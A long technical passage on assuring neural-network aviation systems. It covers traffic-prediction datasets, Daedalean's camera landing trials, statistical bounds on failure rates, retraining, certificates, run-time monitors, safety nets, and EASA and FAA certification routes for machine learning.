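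The limit on wrong pixels in Santa Cruz and colleagues' theorem is probably the most useful reply, because it replaces the requirement that the images match with a condition that engineers can test. Software could draw the runway as it should look from the estimated pose and reject the estimate if too many pixels differ from the camera image, much as a flight monitor would. Santa Cruz and colleagues point out that a large object blocking the view, or a change in lighting across the whole image, can push the number of wrong pixels over the limit. The guarantee then no longer applies, but the system may be able to detect this and warn the pilot.

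Generated images are more reliable for finding faults than for proving that a controller is safe. An engineer can recreate a counterexample in another simulator, or with a real camera, and see whether the controller still fails. Akinwande and colleagues cite work on robots in which failures found in a world model also occurred in the real system. A proof can't be checked this way, because the controller might fail on an image that the generator left out.

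The first mismatch with non-towered airports is in the available data. Bougacha and colleagues chose 260 of the world's busiest airports, kept to ideal weather, required painted threshold markings, and removed smaller runways with other types of markings. A developer would therefore need new images of the faded paint, narrow strips and plain thresholds that a camera is likely to see at a small airport.

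## Testing what proof cannot reach

A proof covers every flight in its model, but only observation can show whether real flights stay within that model. The proofs in the earlier sections leave at least four assumptions to be tested this way:

| Assumption | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Other pilots and drivers move within the modelled limits | Recordings of real traffic |
| Sensors detect every intruder, with errors no larger than stated | Flights past aircraft in known positions, including some that broadcast nothing |
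| The simulator moves aircraft and vehicles as they really move | Comparison of simulated paths with recorded ones |
| The training and test data cover the ODD | A count of examples in each part of it |

### What recorded traffic shows

Much of the evidence on the first assumption comes from Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport in Pennsylvania, which has no tower. The TrajAir dataset contains 111 days of ADS-B positions from the airport. Its successor, TartanAviation, adds 222 days, along with radio recordings and camera images.

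Prutsch and colleagues used both to train and test ASCENT, a network that takes 11 seconds of an aircraft's path and predicts five possible paths for the next two minutes. These are the average errors at the end of the two minutes, over four separate weeks of TrajAir data:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Assume constant speed and direction | 4.21 km |
| TrajAirNet, published with the dataset | 1.55 km |
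| ASCENT | 0.58 km |

The first row matters most for the proofs, because those for ACAS Xu assumed that the intruder flies straight. Near an airport, an aircraft's position predicted on that assumption is off by more than 4 kilometres after two minutes. The assumption matters much less over the last few seconds before a collision.

ASCENT's error is still almost four times the 500 feet that Julian and colleagues used to define a near midair collision. It also understates the error to expect in flight, because it counts only the closest of the five predictions, which an assistant could not identify at the time. On the full dataset, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.26 kilometres when ASCENT received 40 seconds of history and could make 20 predictions. Some of that improvement probably comes just from making more predictions.

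A developer could use a verifier to check the landing assistant against every predicted path, but the real aircraft might not follow any of them.

ASCENT also shows that a network can be less accurate outside the range of its training data. TrajAir includes only aircraft within 5 kilometres of the runway. When Prutsch and colleagues trained on it and tested on TartanAviation data from the same airport, which extend farther out, the error was about 1.2 kilometres. It dropped to about 0.6 kilometres when they removed the more distant aircraft from the test. The network also learns the runway's position only implicitly, so Prutsch and colleagues expect it to need further training before it works at another airport.

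These recordings cannot test the assumption about sensors, because an aircraft without ADS-B does not appear in them. TartanAviation's camera images might show some of those aircraft. The recordings are also of little use for checking the ground vehicles in Boeing's simulator.

### Adding the radio calls

Pilots' radio calls should help with prediction. Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested this on the Pittsburgh-Butler data. One model transcribed each call, and a language model identified the aircraft it came from and assigned that aircraft an intention, such as landing on runway 8 or leaving to the north. A third network combined that intention with the aircraft's recent path.

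On 250 calls, the system got about a third of the words wrong but identified the right aircraft 95 percent of the time and the right intention 83 percent of the time. It used background information, including a list of nearby aircraft and their positions, and without this information it identified only 33 percent of intentions correctly.

In a week with complete recordings, the average error after two minutes was 0.49 kilometres, counting only the best of ten predictions. When the researchers retrained the network without intentions, the error rose to about 1.08 kilometres.

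A second test in the same study suggests that the calls account for less of the improvement. The researchers kept the original network but shuffled the intentions among the aircraft, and the error rose by only 0.16 kilometres, to about 0.65. A shuffled intention contains no useful information about its aircraft. Anyone without a radio could assign random intentions and get the same error, so the network retrained without intentions was performing worse than it needed to. The information in the calls therefore accounts for at most about 0.16 kilometres of the improvement.

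ASCENT, which uses no radio calls, had slightly lower errors in two other weeks that both studies tested, even though it made five predictions instead of ten. The comparison is rough because the Georgia Tech team used only the periods with audio.

Calls may be more useful for recognising a conflict than for predicting a position. Darrell and colleagues gave six language models 94 invented scenarios at Half Moon Bay, each with a radio transcript and a weather report, and asked whether the situation was normal or dangerous. Pilots had reviewed the correct answers. The table shows each model's best result:

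| Model | Dangers missed, of 63 | False alarms, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 0 |

The researchers chose the best of six ways of prompting each model using the same scenarios they tested it on, so these results are somewhat optimistic. Mistral's accuracy, for example, was 90 percent with one prompt and 36 percent with another.

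Two thirds of the scenarios were dangerous, a far higher share than in real traffic, and a missing position call was enough for a scenario to count as dangerous. Pilots often leave out calls, so a system using this definition might raise alarms on many ordinary days. Frequent alarms would be tolerable for reviewing flights afterwards, which is the use Darrell and colleagues propose, but not for ordering go-arounds.

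For Boeing's landing assistant, the main consequence is that more training cannot make up for missing information. Its eight inputs include no radio calls or stated intentions. Suppose a truck is waiting beside the runway, and in half of such cases the driver is about to cross. The eight inputs are the same whether or not the driver is about to cross, so the network must give the same score. The most accurate score would be 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.75, so the assistant would continue every time. An assistant that used radio calls could tell the two cases apart if the driver announced the crossing.

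With 17 percent of intentions wrong, it would be safer to let a call trigger a go-around but never cancel one.

### The FAA and Daedalean flight trials

The FAA study of Daedalean's camera-based landing system includes a small but well-documented set of flight tests. On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing made two flights in Florida with FAA observers aboard. One network found the runway in the image, a second measured its shape, and conventional software calculated the aircraft's position and smoothed the result. The team chose some runways from the training data and some new to the networks, then compared the system's guidance with GPS.

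| Runway | Approaches in training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Worked, but briefly lost the runway during deliberately sharp turns |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Worked, starting closer to the runway as the light faded |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 | Worked by day; did not start in low light |
| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Worked twice, failed to lock on to the runway twice |
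| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Worked, despite sun glare |

AVweb's summary describes this performance as robust, which is fair for the approaches in glare, but the system failed on two of its seven approaches to unfamiliar runways. With so few approaches, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 71 percent. FAA pilots also noted that in the evening the system did not detect a runway they could still see, though the low-light landing was outside its stated limits. Between airports, it briefly misidentified a river with two bridges as a runway.

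The study gives conflicting accounts of the two failures at Vero Beach. According to the main text, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system detected that its estimate was too uncertain and gave no guidance. An appendix lists two approaches on which the system locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The appendix seems to have swapped the two flights, and if so, these are the same two approaches. The difference matters because Daedalean's hazard analysis rates undetected wrong guidance as major with a pilot aboard and catastrophic without one.

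Daedalean had switched off its check for unfamiliar images during the trials because the check was unfinished. The developers had added it by the time they wrote up the trials, and they found that it easily rejected the images that had led to the wrong guidance. This result is useful, but rejecting images from a known failure is an easier test than flying to another set of new runways.

Some errors came from outside the networks. The system uses the runway's width, which it looks up in a database, to calculate distance, and a slightly wrong width made the aircraft appear closer and lower than it was.

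The trials also covered little of a normal arrival at a non-towered airport. The system is meant to work from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, and the developers exclude all of the traffic pattern except a long final approach.

To measure how well its data covered even this limited domain, Daedalean divided each of three position measurements into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 cells. About 700 of them contained at least one image. Most of the empty cells represented situations that are too dangerous to fly on purpose but in which a pilot might most need help, such as a steep approach from well to one side.

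A cell counts as filled once it contains a single image, whatever the weather or the runway. Adding three more measurements, such as the sun's height, would create a million cells, most of them probably empty. The developers conclude that their data were not complete enough because they included too little bad weather and no desert.

### How many clean approaches are enough

Suppose that each approach fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n approaches in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

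(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The table assumes a test fleet that flies 1,000 approaches a day:

| Failure rate to rule out | Approaches without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 100 million, the Grand Caravan's target for catastrophic failures | 300 million | 800 years |

One failure raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a fleet with one failure would need about 4.7 million approaches to support a rate of one in a million. If the developer changes the network in response, the earlier approaches no longer count directly, because they used a different network.

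The trials must also be independent, and images from the same approach are not. Daedalean calculated that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and labeling them would take 20 people about six weeks. At 70 knots, an aircraft crosses the system's working range in about 87 seconds, so the million images would come from only about 1,900 approaches. If all of them succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 640 approaches.

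### Ways to need fewer flights

Simulation makes it easy to test many approaches. Three million simulated approaches without a failure would support a failure rate of one in a million, but only for the conditions the simulator reproduces. Suppose one real approach in 10,000 includes something the simulator never produces, such as a deer on the runway, and the assistant fails in half of those cases. The real failure rate would then be at least 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times higher.

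Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × (w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ)

where fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is how often that situation occurs in reality divided by how often it occurs in the test. If one approach in 10,000 involves a conflict and the developer simulates only conflicts, every weight is 1/10,000. Then 30,000 clean runs support a rate of one missed conflict in 100 million approaches, instead of the 300 million runs needed otherwise.

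This works only if the developer knows how common conflicts are. If the true figure were one in 1,000, the same 30,000 runs would support a failure rate ten times higher. The method also doesn't cover situations that the test never generates. If the test generates a situation too rarely, that situation's weight becomes so large that a single failure can dominate the estimate.

Another option is to assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. Daedalean assumed a normal distribution for its second network's errors. A million independent images would then be enough to estimate the average error to within 0.03 of a standard deviation, and the distribution would give the probability of a rare, large error. For example, an error of more than six standard deviations would occur about twice in a billion images.

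The developers' own plots depart from the assumed bell curve mainly at the extremes, where the assumption matters most. They also did not have a million test images, so they illustrated the calculation with results from a smaller set. That set left out one runway on which the network was consistently off, probably because the training data included too little of it, although a real aircraft might have to land on a runway like that.

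Assuming that errors in successive images are independent can be even more misleading. Daedalean considered a system that misses the runway in 10 percent of images and loses track of it after ten misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of losing track during five minutes at six images a second would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. But the second network's errors typically persisted for about three seconds, or 18 images. If the misses came in bursts of that length, there would be about ten bursts in the five minutes, and the system would lose track of the runway in each one.

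The same problem affects backup systems. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) proposes cameras on the nose and both wings for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the runway centreline after touchdown. Low sun can blind all three cameras at once, and networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes, so the three camera channels may not fail independently. If their failures were independent and each channel failed once in 1,000 landings, all three would fail together only once in a billion. A developer could then hope to test each channel over a few thousand landings and multiply the results. Measuring how often the channels fail together without assuming independence would take on the order of a billion landings.

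## Retraining a failed network and guarding it in flight

If a verifier finds a case where the landing assistant fails to go around when a vehicle is on the runway, the developer can retrain the network, or keep it and add a monitor that overrides it in flight. Most developers will probably need both, because retraining corrects only the failures someone has found, and a monitor that often overrides the network will cause many needless go-arounds.

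### Retraining on the failures

The simplest repair is to add the counterexample to the training data with the correct answer. Developers could look that answer up in the table for ACAS Xu, but for the landing assistant they would have to take it from the rule or rerun the simulator from that state. One new example among thousands may have little effect, or it may correct the network at that point but not a metre away.

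A network trained by reinforcement learning has no labelled examples, so developers would retrain it on simulated runs that start from the failing states. This would suit Boeing's avoidance network, whose simulator rarely produced the nearly parallel encounters in which Marabou found violations. Some runs should start several seconds before the failure, when a different turn could still prevent it. However, training more on rare situations can make the network worse in common ones.

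Developers can also train for provable bounds. For a snapshot from a collision run, this training raises the lowest score that bound propagation allows anywhere in a box around the snapshot, whereas ordinary training raises the score at the snapshot. If the final sum g is 2 at the snapshot but its lower bound over the box is 0.5, using the bound instead raises the usual measure of error, −ln p, from 0.13 to 0.47, so training adjusts the weights more strongly. Each training step takes longer, and the network often becomes less accurate on ordinary examples, partly because some boxes contain inputs for which the other decision is right.

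Another option is to simplify the network and its task until a verifier can handle them. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, did this for a simulated spacecraft that docks with another. Their first controller, with two hidden layers of 256 units, sometimes steered the spacecraft away from its target for many steps before turning back. They cut each layer to 20 units, replaced tanh with ReLU, changed the reward to favour steady progress, and reduced the starting distance in training from 150 metres to 5.

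Marabou then proved, for all 71 pieces of the region the researchers examined, that after some number of steps, at most 12, either the distance to the target or the speed has fallen. The slowest piece took about 72 minutes. To prove that the spacecraft docks, the researchers would also have to show that once it starts approaching, it keeps getting closer, which they leave to future work.

### Learning a certificate with the controller

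A certificate is a second function, V, that assigns a number to every state. With limits β < α and a minimum decrease ε > 0, it must satisfy three conditions:

V(x) ≤ β for every starting state x

V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x

V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε whenever V(x) ≤ β and x is not a goal state, where x′ is the next state

V starts at β or below and can only fall until the aircraft reaches its goal, so the aircraft cannot enter an unsafe state on the way. If V has a minimum, it cannot fall forever, so the aircraft must eventually arrive. A verifier does not have to analyze the whole flight because each condition covers at most one step.

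Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, trained a certificate and a controller together for the docking problem. After each round of training, they used Marabou to search for counterexamples. They then retrained with added points near each counterexample, so that the fix was less likely to apply to only that input.

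Plain certificates succeeded in one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours, for starting positions within 1 metre of the target in each direction. Fixing V in advance for goal and unsafe states extended this to 3 metres. A chain of five certificates, each proving that the spacecraft would reach the area an earlier one covered, extended it to 11 metres in just over 5.7 hours. These are large gains, but each controller had only 40 hidden units and the state had four variables.

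The guaranteed time limit can also be very loose. The researchers set ε to one ten-millionth. If V could fall by 1 in total, the proof would allow ten million steps, although docking typically took 50 to 60 steps in simulation. At one decision per second, ten million steps would take a landing assistant 116 days, so its certificate would need a much larger ε to guarantee a landing within the fuel limit. V would also have to keep falling during a go-around, while the aircraft flies away from the runway, for any traffic behavior the model allows.

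### Why every property needs another check

Retraining can change all the weights, so proofs about the old network don't cover the new one. For example, training the landing assistant to detect more vehicles on the runway could also raise its scores for vehicles parked safely to one side, which would break the rule that it must continue in that case.

Good performance on the main task would not reveal such a change. Mandal and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs for each of several docking controllers. Two of them, one with layers of 32 units and one with layers of 64, docked every time, but the 32-unit controller obeyed the speed limit in 5 percent of runs and the 64-unit controller obeyed it in all of them.

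Rechecking a rule about single decisions may take seconds for a network this small, but repeating a closed-loop proof can take hundreds of processor-hours. A proof is valid however the developer trained the network, but passing a test is weak evidence if the test case was in the training data. A developer who retrains the network on failed test cases therefore needs new tests.

### The Collins and Boeing architecture

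In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor can replace the learned controller's output with a backup's during flight. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four things a monitor can watch: the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, and the state of the aircraft.

Collins Aerospace and its partners first demonstrated the idea on a Boeing taxiing system, in which a network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Monitors made their own estimates from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The team deliberately trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened by commanding the aircraft to slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates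 time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the later collision-avoidance demonstration needed a second plan. Cofer's 2023 slides show the sequence:

1. A detection function receives the intruder's ADS-B position and raises an alert.
2. The neural network and a backup planner each propose a path.
3. Collins software predicts the intruder's path and the ownship's path under each plan.
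4. The software assesses whether the ownship would stay well clear, and a selector sends one plan to the system that flies the aircraft.

The trials included different encounter geometries, a moving area of bad weather, and replanning to extend the period assessed. Flying a deliberately defective network was a useful test of the design because the monitor checks only the predicted separation and does not have to identify the fault inside the network. But the slides do not report how often the selector switched correctly or needlessly, and a deliberately broken network may be easier to catch than one with a rare flaw.

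In a 2020 talk, Cofer asked whether engineers can make the monitor and backup simpler to verify than the network. They probably can for separation, since predicting the distance between two known paths takes only basic geometry. The decision to land or go around, which Cofer listed as a further problem for the project, is harder to monitor because the monitor would have to judge whether a waiting truck is about to move.

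### Choosing when to switch

A monitor should leave the network in control for as long as possible but switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. It should accept the network's command only if the backup could keep the aircraft safe from every state the aircraft could reach by the next check.

The US Air Force's F-16s carry a well-tested example, Auto GCAS, which prevents crashes into the ground. It contains no neural network. It waits until after a human pilot would have reacted, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), it has saved 13 pilots since 2014. Its task is simpler than a landing assistant's because the ground does not move and pulling up is nearly always right.

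For a landing, take the earlier example of a Caravan approaching a service road at 40 metres per second. If it starts to climb τ seconds after a go-around command, the command must come at least 85 + 40τ metres before the road for the aircraft to cross at the required height of 15 metres. If the monitor checks once a second and the position may be wrong by 10 metres, it has to switch another 50 metres earlier:

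| Response | Delay | Last safe distance | Switching distance | Time to the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 5 s | 285 m | 335 m | 8.4 s |
| Automatic | 1 s | 125 m | 175 m | 4.4 s |

At the switching distance, the monitor must order a go-around unless it can rule out that a vehicle will be on the road when the aircraft arrives. A vehicle moving at 6 metres per second could be there if it is within 50 metres of the runway with a pilot's response, or within 26 metres with an automatic one. A slower response therefore uses more distance and causes more needless go-arounds.

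Calculating B in advance is difficult when several aircraft are involved. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes software that instead checks a complete escape plan during flight. Before accepting a command from the main controller, the software simulates the backup controller's commands from the resulting state until the aircraft are permanently safe. If the plan works, the software stores it and accepts the command. Otherwise, the aircraft follow the last plan that passed. Neither controller has to be correct, because the aircraft rely only on plans that have passed this check.

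The method kept groups of simulated aircraft apart even though both controllers were imperfect. However, the software commanded every aircraft. At a non-towered airport, the check would have to cover everything the other pilots might do until the ownship found a safe place in the pattern.

### Monitors for camera systems

A monitor for a camera-based system has to detect when the network has misread the image. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a check that satellite-navigation receivers use to find a faulty signal. Their network estimates the image positions of four runway corners, with a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. Software finds the aircraft pose that best fits the corners and calculates where they should appear from that pose. With r as the remaining difference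 in each coordinate, it then computes

S = (r₁/σ₁)² + … + (r₈/σ₈)²

The corners supply eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the predicted σ values, S exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 would then reject 1 percent of good images.

The researchers tested the check by shifting the runway's far end by 184 metres. The check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones, but the researchers did not report a detection or false-alarm rate, or test smaller errors. The network was also slightly overconfident, so they suggest increasing σ by about 20 percent. Without that correction, a threshold meant to reject 1 percent of good images would reject about 4 percent. At 30 images a second, even a 1 percent rejection rate would cause a false alarm about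 every three seconds. The system would therefore have to wait for several rejections in a row before warning the pilot, which would delay the detection of a real fault.

The check also misses errors that together are consistent with a different pose. If the network detects a parallel runway of the same size instead of the intended one, all four corners fit an aircraft that is off to one side, and S stays small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors weaken the check and can make a fault undetectable. Comparing the pose with GPS would catch many of these cases, but the camera would then no longer be an independent backup.

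*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the network's internal features instead. The method breaks the network's activity into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to runway edges or threshold markings and others to the style of a particular image source. The monitor accepts an image only if enough useful patterns are active. It needed 34 of them, and 78 percent of those appeared at similar rates across four image sources, which suggests that they reflect the scene more than the style of the source.

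The monitor's AUROC was 0.96, meaning that a random image with a runway had a 96 percent chance of scoring higher than a random image without one. This differs from the detection rate, which depends on how many false alarms are allowed. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the monitor would catch about 80 percent of the images without a runway at a 5 percent false alarm rate, but only 56 percent at a 1 percent rate.

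The task was also fairly easy because the negative examples were crops with all four runway corners out of view. The result therefore does not show that the monitor can detect when the network has misplaced a runway's corners. A network can also rely on the right patterns and still be inaccurate. A second network, trained from scratch, relied on scene-related patterns almost as much as the first (80 percent against 82), but its average error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4.

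### Safety nets

A safety net corrects a network's known errors by storing the correct answers. Developers run the network at every point of a grid covering its inputs, compare each output with a reference policy, and save the policy's answer in a table wherever the two differ. In flight, the software rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point. If the table has an answer for that point, the software uses it. Otherwise, it uses the network's output.

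Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The number of exceptions and the last row are calculated from their figures:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with reference | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Size of networks and exceptions | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
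| Size of a plain table, one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the reference at every grid point, even if the network is poor, because a worse network only makes the table longer. This is a stronger result than testing could give, but between grid points the answer depends on the rounding. An earlier version used verification tools to cover whole boxes of inputs, but only for one pair of speeds and one time to closest approach.

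The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X would need, but a plain table of the best advice at each grid point would take less space than their safety nets and behave identically. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VerticalCAS version to about 20 MiB, which is still not much smaller than a plain table. The method could be worthwhile for the full ACAS Xu, which has about 1.2 billion states in each part, too many for a plain table. Christensen and colleagues have not built a safety net for ACAS Xu, and they expect it would be much larger than their current ones.

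Boeing's landing assistant is a poor candidate because it has no reference policy. Its eight inputs would also give a grid of about 13 trillion points, with positions every 100 metres, headings every 10 degrees and ten values for each speed. Even that grid would be too coarse, since rounding a truck's position to the nearest 100 metres could move it on or off the runway.

### When the protection fails

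A monitor that relies on the same broadcast positions as the network will also miss any vehicle that doesn't broadcast. If one conflict in 50 involves such a vehicle, both will miss at least one conflict in 50, however rarely they fail otherwise.

Layers of protection can also interfere with each other. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a controller protected by limits on quantities such as speed and angle of attack, a monitor for collisions and airspace boundaries, and a human safety pilot. The collision monitor has to work within those limits. If it predicts a steeper climb than the stall protection allows, the aircraft will not clear the obstacle by the predicted margin.

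The backup may also be unsafe. A go-around in a busy pattern can lead to a collision with another aircraft, so the monitor should check the climb path before switching and have other options, such as landing and stopping short.

Developers who use an established collision-avoidance system as the backup still need to test it in the traffic pattern. AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) reports that ACAS X behaved differently near airports than en route in Reliable Robotics' flight tests. The company considers this consistent with how pilots adjust their procedures around visual traffic, so the difference is not evidence of a fault.

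A pilot who carries out the backup manoeuvre has very little time to decide. Christensen and colleagues assume that pilots first assess whether they can follow an advisory safely. In the go-around example, the aircraft covers another 40 metres during each second of that assessment. If the pilot took seven seconds instead of five, an aircraft that received the command at 335 metres would cross the road at about 10 metres, below the required 15. An automatic go-around would avoid the delay, but the pilot would have no chance to reject a command to climb into traffic that the monitor had missed.

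## Building the case for certification

To get a system certified, a developer must show the regulator that the system meets the airworthiness rules. They usually agree in advance on a means of compliance, which is the evidence the regulator will accept for each rule. For conventional software, this is normally DO-178C. Regulators have not yet settled on an equivalent for neural networks, so a developer who has proved something about a landing assistant must also work out which rules the proof can be used as evidence for.

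### What a proof counts for in ordinary software

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C published in 2011, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must write the requirement in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify their assumptions and show that the method is sound. They still have to run some tests on the flight computer, because a proof about a program does not show that the program works on that hardware.

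Structural coverage means little once proofs replace tests, so developers instead have to show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that no data affect a result they shouldn't, and that all the code has a purpose.

Developers could probably do all of this for the program that evaluates Boeing's landing assistant. For example, they could prove that it calculates the final sum g to within 0.001, which would justify the rounding margin suggested earlier.

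The network's behaviour is much harder to cover. A proof of a region rule covers that rule completely, but the set of rules must also be complete. The earlier rule for a stationary vehicle covers only about one part in 150,000, by volume, of the narrower space of landing situations. This figure understates the rule's value because parked vehicles are common, but developers would still have to write and justify many more rules. They also could not show that every weight has a purpose.

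If nobody checks a verifier's answers, DO-178C also requires developers to qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that it is reliable enough for the job. The wrong answers in the verification competitions suggest that some of the fastest tools would be difficult to qualify. A small program that only checks finished proofs would be easier to qualify.

### Evidence about what the network learned

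EASA uses learning assurance to address the missing link between requirements and weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers must give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the trained component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust.

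Local robustness checks like those by Kouvaros and colleagues are evidence of stability, and similar checks near the edges of the operational design domain (ODD) would be evidence of robustness. Generalisation, meaning performance on new examples from the ODD, is a statistical question, and EASA asks for a numerical bound on it in its guidance.

There are very different ways to get such a bound. Suppose the assistant may miss at most one conflict in 10,000, the limit calculated earlier for the Grand Caravan. One type of bound uses only the training data and allows for every network that training could have produced. If each of the 17,793 weights and biases takes 32 bits, there are at most 2⁵⁶⁹³⁷⁶ such networks. If the trained network gets all n independent training conflicts right, then at 95 percent confidence its true miss rate is at most

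(569,376 × ln 2 + ln 20) / n

Reducing this to one in 10,000 would take about 3.9 billion conflicts. If the developer instead tests the finished network on conflicts not used in training, the earlier bound of about 3/n applies, and 30,000 conflicts without a miss are enough. Sharper theoretical bounds exist, but a separate test is probably the better choice for this network. Either result would apply only to conflicts like those the simulator generates.

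In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace reported on a joint project, ForMuLA, that applied formal methods to a network estimating the remaining life of mechanical bearings. They concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour against several of EASA's objectives, but that the tools need to scale better. This is encouraging for small networks, although the bearing estimates were for maintenance on the ground, where an error is less urgent than on final approach. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is still exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance.

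### The European proposals

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), they set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

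In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will at first limit how critical an AI system can be and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers can still retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change process, which would suit the landing assistant.

The draft concept paper of June 2026, Proposed Issue 03, is guidance, not law. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation ended on 12 August.

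EASA does not mention formal methods in its announcements of these two documents or in its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators. In that paper, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how a developer verified the model's performance, generalisation and robustness, but does not specify a technique. A developer could answer with a proof, but has no published guarantee of how much testing the proof would replace.

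The unsigned blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) summarises the draft's opening chapters. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the uncertainty within known limits. This approach fits an image network well, but for an eight-input network, a verifier can check every input against a given rule, and the uncertainty is mostly about whether the rules are right and the inputs accurate.

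The human role also affects how EASA would classify the assistant. If it only advises the pilot to go around, it is Level 1 (assistance). If it starts the go-around itself under the pilot's supervision, it is Level 2, and with no pilot it would be Level 3. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations.

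Keeping the assistant at Level 1, however, leads to more needless go-arounds, because it must order them earlier to give the pilot time to respond.

### The delayed industry standard

Aviation regulators usually rely on standards that industry committees write. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working on one for machine learning since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee planned to publish it in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

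The volume of comments makes the delay understandable. The first SAE ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft. EASA has reason to want the standard soon because it hopes to use it to support the new European rules.

The first version will cover only networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and nothing above DAL C. Reinforcement learning will have to wait for a second version, and EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what that would require.

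The draft treats the network and its data processing as one unit, a "machine learning constituent". Developers first specify, train and verify the constituent, then implement it as ordinary software or hardware under the existing standards. Between those steps, they have to show that the version on the aircraft performs like the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers can check this only after integrating the pieces of software, not for each piece separately.

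### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has started with individual applications instead of general rules. The clearest precedent is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a compact neural network and chose a DAL D function, the lowest level with any safety effect. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, the FAA's document for resolving unusual certification questions.

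This precedent is useful for a small supervised network, but the cruise function has two advantages over the landing assistant. A pilot has plenty of time to reject a poor altitude, and the developers could presumably compare the network with the algorithm it replaced, whereas Boeing's assistant has no such algorithm for comparison.

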